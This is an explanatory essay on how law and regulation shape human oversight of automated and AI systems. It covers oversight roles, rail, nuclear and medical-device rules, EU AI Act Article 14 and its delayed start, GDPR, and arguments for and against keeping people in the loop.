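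The law can also discourage human involvement by not requiring it. Trading programs buy and sell shares in millionths of a second. American regulators could require a person to approve each trade, but they don't, and a firm that added this step voluntarily would lose to faster rivals.

Crootof and colleagues also looked for laws that prohibit human involvement and found none. The closest examples were mandatory sentencing laws and the tables that fix compensation for workplace injuries, both of which limit what a judge or official can decide.

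Legislators wrote many of these rules for other purposes. A hospital may therefore have a doctor oversee a program because this arrangement spared the developer an FDA review, without anyone asking whether the doctor would catch the program's mistakes.

### Nine roles

Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that a person in the loop might play. The table shows how each role would apply to a reviewer at an agency whose program flags benefit claims as possible fraud, and gives a possible way to measure success in that role.

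| Role | What the reviewer does | A possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Finds claims that the program has wrongly flagged | False accusations that remain |
| Resilience | Takes over when the program breaks down | Days of payments missed |
| Justificatory | Explains the decision to the claimant | Claimants who understand the reasons |
| Dignitary | Makes sure a person, not only a machine, judges the claimant | Claimants who had a hearing |
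| Accountability | Answers for the decision | Decisions with a named person who had the power to change them |
| Stand-in | Shows that the agency has done something about the risks | The reviewer's presence |
| Friction | Slows the process down | Accusations per day |
| Warm body | Keeps a job that the program might have replaced | Jobs kept |
| Interface | Helps claimants deal with the program | Forms completed correctly |

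These roles have different requirements. A reviewer must be able to change the result to correct errors. To explain a decision, a reviewer must understand how the program reached it, but doesn't need the power to change it. A reviewer who is there only to take the blame needs neither that power nor that understanding, and becomes a moral crumple zone.

Claimants may not be able to tell whether the person reviewing their case has any real influence over the decision. In *Strange Loops*, Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019) distinguish between a person actually influencing a decision and only appearing to. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a clerk at a motor vehicle office who can only reply "that's all the computer will let me do". Someone who argues with this clerk won't change the decision, and may miss the chance to challenge it where they could succeed. Brennan-Marquez and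 colleagues add that the public can't properly debate whether to automate a decision if people still appear to be making it.

Reviewers can also lack the time to fill two roles at once. Suppose the program flags 1,000 claims a week, 300 of them wrongly, and the reviewers have 500 hours. If their role is corrective, they might spend five minutes on each of the 800 clearest cases and two hours on each of the 200 doubtful ones. That takes about 467 hours and might leave 60 false accusations. If their role is dignitary, they might give every claimant a half-hour conversation, which takes all 500 hours and might leave 100 false accusations. The first plan leaves fewer false accusations, but most of the accused never speak to anyone.

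Both plans satisfy a law that requires only "human review", but nobody could say which had succeeded until the law or the agency defined the review's purpose. The roles may conflict less than these invented figures suggest, because a conversation can also reveal errors, as Michigan's benefit-fraud cases seem to show. But an agency would not learn how much they conflict unless it had decided whether to count false accusations or hearings.

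### Rules for trains, reactors and medical devices

In three industries, US regulators already treat the person and the machine as a single system. The Federal Railroad Administration has the most detailed rules, which cover equipment such as positive train control, a system that stops a train automatically to prevent an accident. Designers must keep drivers actively involved for at least 30 minutes at a time, warn them well before they must act, and show what the automation has just done and why. Under the rules, a screen should use no more than seven colours, with urgent information in the centre and less urgent information at the lower right.

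The Nuclear Regulatory Commission changed its rules after the accident at Three Mile Island. Certain applicants for permission to build a reactor must now submit a control room design that reflects "state-of-the-art human factor principles", and a programme for improving procedures and training. Separate guidelines give the details. They run to 563 pages, cover displays, alarms, workstations and automation, and address problems like the misleading valve light of 1979.

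The FDA requires the makers of certain devices, such as machines that give chest compressions, to test whether the intended users can operate them effectively. In its guidance, the agency asks for an interface that is "logical and intuitive to use" but doesn't specify colours or positions. It concentrates on the conditions of use, such as a room too dark to read the display or too noisy to hear an alarm, several models of the same device in one room, or a moving ambulance.

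Crootof and colleagues draw lessons from these industries about people as well as equipment. Training should give overseers the right amount of trust in a computer, which is difficult because both too much and too little are dangerous. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov rightly doubted a computer's report that American missiles were on their way. But the captain of the USS John S. McCain distrusted the ship's new navigation system because it kept going wrong, and so often used the backup manual mode that contributed to the collision.

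Organisations also have to make it safe for an overseer to disagree with the machine. Many American states require doctors to consult an algorithm that scores a patient's risk of misusing opioids. Appriss, the company that makes the score, says the score doesn't replace the doctor's judgement. But a doctor who prescribes opioids to a patient with a bad score risks prosecution, so even a well-trained doctor who is sure the score is wrong has a strong reason to follow it.

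### Do these rules suit general-purpose AI?

All of these rules depend on the regulator knowing roughly who will use the machine and for what. A train driver, for example, has passed a course and sits in a familiar cab. The FDA's guidance is less specific than the railway rules, probably because medical devices have more varied users and surroundings. The users and surroundings of a general-purpose AI agent vary even more, since the same model may book a holiday for one person and edit a company's database for another. Models also change several times a year, so a 563-page guide to their screens would soon be out of date.

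Requirements to keep records and check assumptions carry over better. Railway companies are expected to log hazards and record their assumptions about human performance, so that they can later compare them with experience. The developer of a coding agent could do the same, recording, for example, an assumption that users read each command before approving it. Anthropic essentially tested this assumption in its experiment with dangerous commands, and it did not hold. Anthropic ran that test voluntarily, but a regulator could require every developer to run one.

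Regulators can also write detailed rules for a particular use of a general-purpose model. A hospital that uses one to sort emergency patients knows its staff, their shifts and the screens they work with. It could test the model together with all of these, as the FDA's guidance recommends, and repeat the test when the model changes.

It is hard to say how much these rules have improved safety. Crootof and colleagues describe all three industries as successful, but mostly explain the rules instead of measuring their effects. They also acknowledge that the rules deal with deaths and injuries, which are much easier to count than violations of someone's dignity or rights.

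### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is meant to protect both rights and safety. Its oversight rules apply to "high-risk" systems, including many that screen job applicants, assess students or help to run critical infrastructure. Article 14 sets out how providers, the companies that develop these systems, must make oversight possible. Article 26 sets duties for deployers, the organisations that use the systems.

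Crootof and colleagues criticised the 2021 draft because it made nobody responsible for the human-machine system as a whole. Providers had to build systems that people could oversee, but deployers only had to follow the providers' instructions. The preamble said overseers should have competence, training and authority, but no article required it. The version adopted in 2024 fixed part of this.

| Issue | 2021 draft | Act as adopted in 2024 |
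|---|---|---|
| What overseers must be able to understand | The system's capacities and limitations, "fully" | Its relevant capacities and limitations, "properly" |
| Who must appoint suitable overseers | No binding duty | The deployer, who must choose people with competence, training and authority and give them the necessary support |
| Acting on a remote biometric identification, such as a face matched in a crowd | Two people must confirm it | Two competent people must confirm it separately, unless the law considers this disproportionate for policing, migration, border control or asylum |

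In both versions, the provider must enable overseers to interpret and override the system's output, and to stop the system. Under the adopted Act, deployers must also monitor the system, keep the logs they control for at least six months, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it poses a risk to health, safety or rights.

The new duty to appoint suitable people is an improvement, but neither article requires anyone to show that these people catch errors. An employer could appoint a trained manager with full authority over a hiring program and then assign them 600 applications a day, which leaves 48 seconds for each. A court might decide that "necessary support" includes enough time, but the Act doesn't specify how much.

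Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness alone is a weak remedy, since explaining the bias to Skitka's participants beforehand only partly reduced their errors.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act, and a year later for AI in products already covered by their own safety laws. Nine days before the first deadline, the EU published Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which postponed both. Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, and explains that the delay should allow time to prepare technical standards. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain Articles 14 and 26.

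Until then, people in the EU have to rely mainly on the GDPR, its data protection law. With some exceptions, it forbids decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they significantly affect someone. Under official guidance, adding a token reviewer doesn't avoid the ban, because the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Reuben Binns and Michael Veale pointed out that the rule focuses on the final decision, when an earlier automated step may already have settled the outcome. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023, when it ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

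Even when the AI Act's oversight rules take effect, they will leave out many uses of AI agents. Article 14 will generally apply when an employer uses a model to rank job applicants, but generally not when a programmer approves commands from a coding agent that runs on the same model, because ordinary programming is not on the list of high-risk uses.

### What different loops can achieve

A law that requires "human oversight" may allow very different arrangements. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) classify these using the oracle machine, an imaginary computer from the theory of computation that can pause and question an outside source, or oracle. In their version, the oracle is a person.

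They call a question a "real query" if different answers can lead to different final results. The person can also stop the machine at any question, but they don't count stopping as a result. This gives them three kinds of loop:

- In *trivial monitoring*, the machine asks no real queries. A route planner offers one route, and the driver takes it or ignores it.
- In *endpoint action*, the machine asks exactly one, and the answer is the final result. The planner offers the fastest route, the most economical and the most reliable, and the driver picks one.
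- In *involved interaction*, the machine can ask any number. The driver wants to visit a relative, the planner asks about dates and luggage, and the two may end up agreeing on a train.

By this definition, the AI Act's two-person check on biometric matches is trivial monitoring, because the two people can block a match but can't choose a different one. A benefits review is also trivial monitoring if the reviewer can only approve or cancel an accusation. "Trivial" refers only to the person's influence on the calculation, and cancelling a false accusation still matters a great deal to the accused.

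Chiodo and colleagues think involved interaction has the greatest potential to make a system safe, because the person can contribute more knowledge and may notice a problem before the machine has finished. This depends on the person paying attention, which the mathematics doesn't cover. A coding agent that changes its approach whenever the user refuses a command is an example of involved interaction, yet Anthropic's testers became much less careful as the number of requests increased.

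More questions also make the result harder to predict. With ten yes-or-no questions, there are 1,024 possible sequences of answers. Chiodo and colleagues treat predicting a result as equivalent to explaining it afterwards, and conclude that every design has to trade explainability against clear responsibility. That conclusion seems too strong, because if the system records all ten answers, an investigator can follow the sequence that occurred even if nobody could have predicted it.

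### Checking the whole system

Crootof and colleagues accept that proper oversight may be too costly in some cases, and that other rules can sometimes achieve the same aim. For example, audits can find errors, and a right to challenge a decision can protect a claimant's dignity. In 2022 Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, reviewed more than 40 policies that required human oversight of them. Green went further than Crootof and colleagues, and argued that such policies often make faulty algorithms look legitimate without fixing them.

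Green would replace this with institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that people can oversee it in the way the agency plans. The public could then review the case before the agency went ahead. Michigan's system would probably have failed even a small test. If 93% of its automatic findings were false, a careful check of 20 would likely have found 18 or 19 false accusations. This approach would cause delay, and the old way of deciding, which would continue in the meantime, may be worse than the algorithm.

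Some problems appear only after a system is in use, so Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as several layers of work for different people. Real-time oversight deals with single results, such as when a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on a patient's scan. Systemic oversight looks for patterns across many results and changes the system or the way people use it. Compliance oversight enforces the law and contracts. For example, an officer may order the hospital to have the model retrained. Each layer needs someone who is explicitly responsible for it and has the time and authority to act.

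Suppose a hospital's program normally misses 2% of brain haemorrhages, but misses 6% after the hospital buys a new scanner. For a radiologist who sees 25 haemorrhages a month, the average would rise from one miss every two months to three, which could easily pass for bad luck. A safety officer who combined 500 haemorrhage cases from several hospitals with the same scanner would see 30 misses instead of 10. The radiologist could not make the pattern as clear by checking each scan more carefully.

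Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that researchers don't yet understand the conditions for effective oversight, and their framework can't show which arrangement works best. Sweden's MASAI trial tested one arrangement on real patients. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden. In the trial, an AI system rated the risk of each mammogram, and two radiologists read only the riskiest, while one read the rest. The system also marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images. Results published in 2025 covered about 106,000 women, randomly assigned to the new arrangement or the old one. Radiologists using the new arrangement found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the old one. They also did 44% fewer readings and raised few extra false alarms.

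The trial doesn't show how much of the gain came from directing the radiologists' attention and how much from the marks on the images. But the AI decided only whether a mammogram needed a second reader, and at least one radiologist examined every mammogram. Examining the images is a much more active job than approving a machine's verdict, and it keeps the radiologists in practice.

### When to leave people out

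The law professor Orly Lobel thinks the debate is biased towards keeping people involved. In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) points out that legislators often restrict automation where it is dangerous but almost never require it where it is safer. Lobel wants them to compare people and machines on six points: how well they perform, how many people they can serve, how well we can understand their decisions, how easily we can trace their failures, how much they are likely to improve, and who is liable when they fail. Where the machine does better, Lobel thinks people should have a right to it, and that in some cases the law should forbid human intervention.

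Requiring a doctor to make the final decision may lead to more deaths if the doctor often rejects better advice. Some of the evidence on oversight supports this concern. When a machine is rarely wrong, even a careful reviewer can add more errors than they remove, and the doctors in Goh and colleagues' trial made little use of a model that outperformed them.

Lobel's main example of a rule that already removes people is less convincing. At high altitudes, airliners may fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation if they have accurate instruments and the autopilot is on. This rule comes closer to banning human control than anything Crootof and colleagues found. But pilots still supervise the autopilot and must take over if it fails, so they remain in the loop.

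Lobel also relies on a US government figure that human error causes 94% of serious crashes. The report behind that figure counted the last failure in the chain of events before each crash, and warned readers not to treat that failure as the cause. Even if drivers did cause 94% of serious crashes, an automated car might make mistakes that drivers don't. A fair comparison needs the machine's record on similar roads, including when a remote assistant or safety driver helped it. In Lobel's child-welfare example, the algorithm helped caseworkers make better decisions, so the benefit came from keeping people involved.

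Lobel is more convincing about a bill that California's legislature passed in 2023, which would have required a human safety driver in every self-driving truck. Supporters presented it as both a safety measure and protection for the state's 60,000 truck drivers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, mainly arguing that existing law gave regulators enough authority. Lobel argues that legislators should decide separately whether the trucks are safe and how to help drivers who lose their jobs. Crootof and colleagues make a similar point about warm-body roles, which people often defend as a way to catch errors. If the requirement is really meant to preserve jobs, the legislature can compare it with paying for retraining. To justify it as a way to prevent crashes, the legislature needs evidence that someone who has watched a truck drive itself for hours can take over in time.
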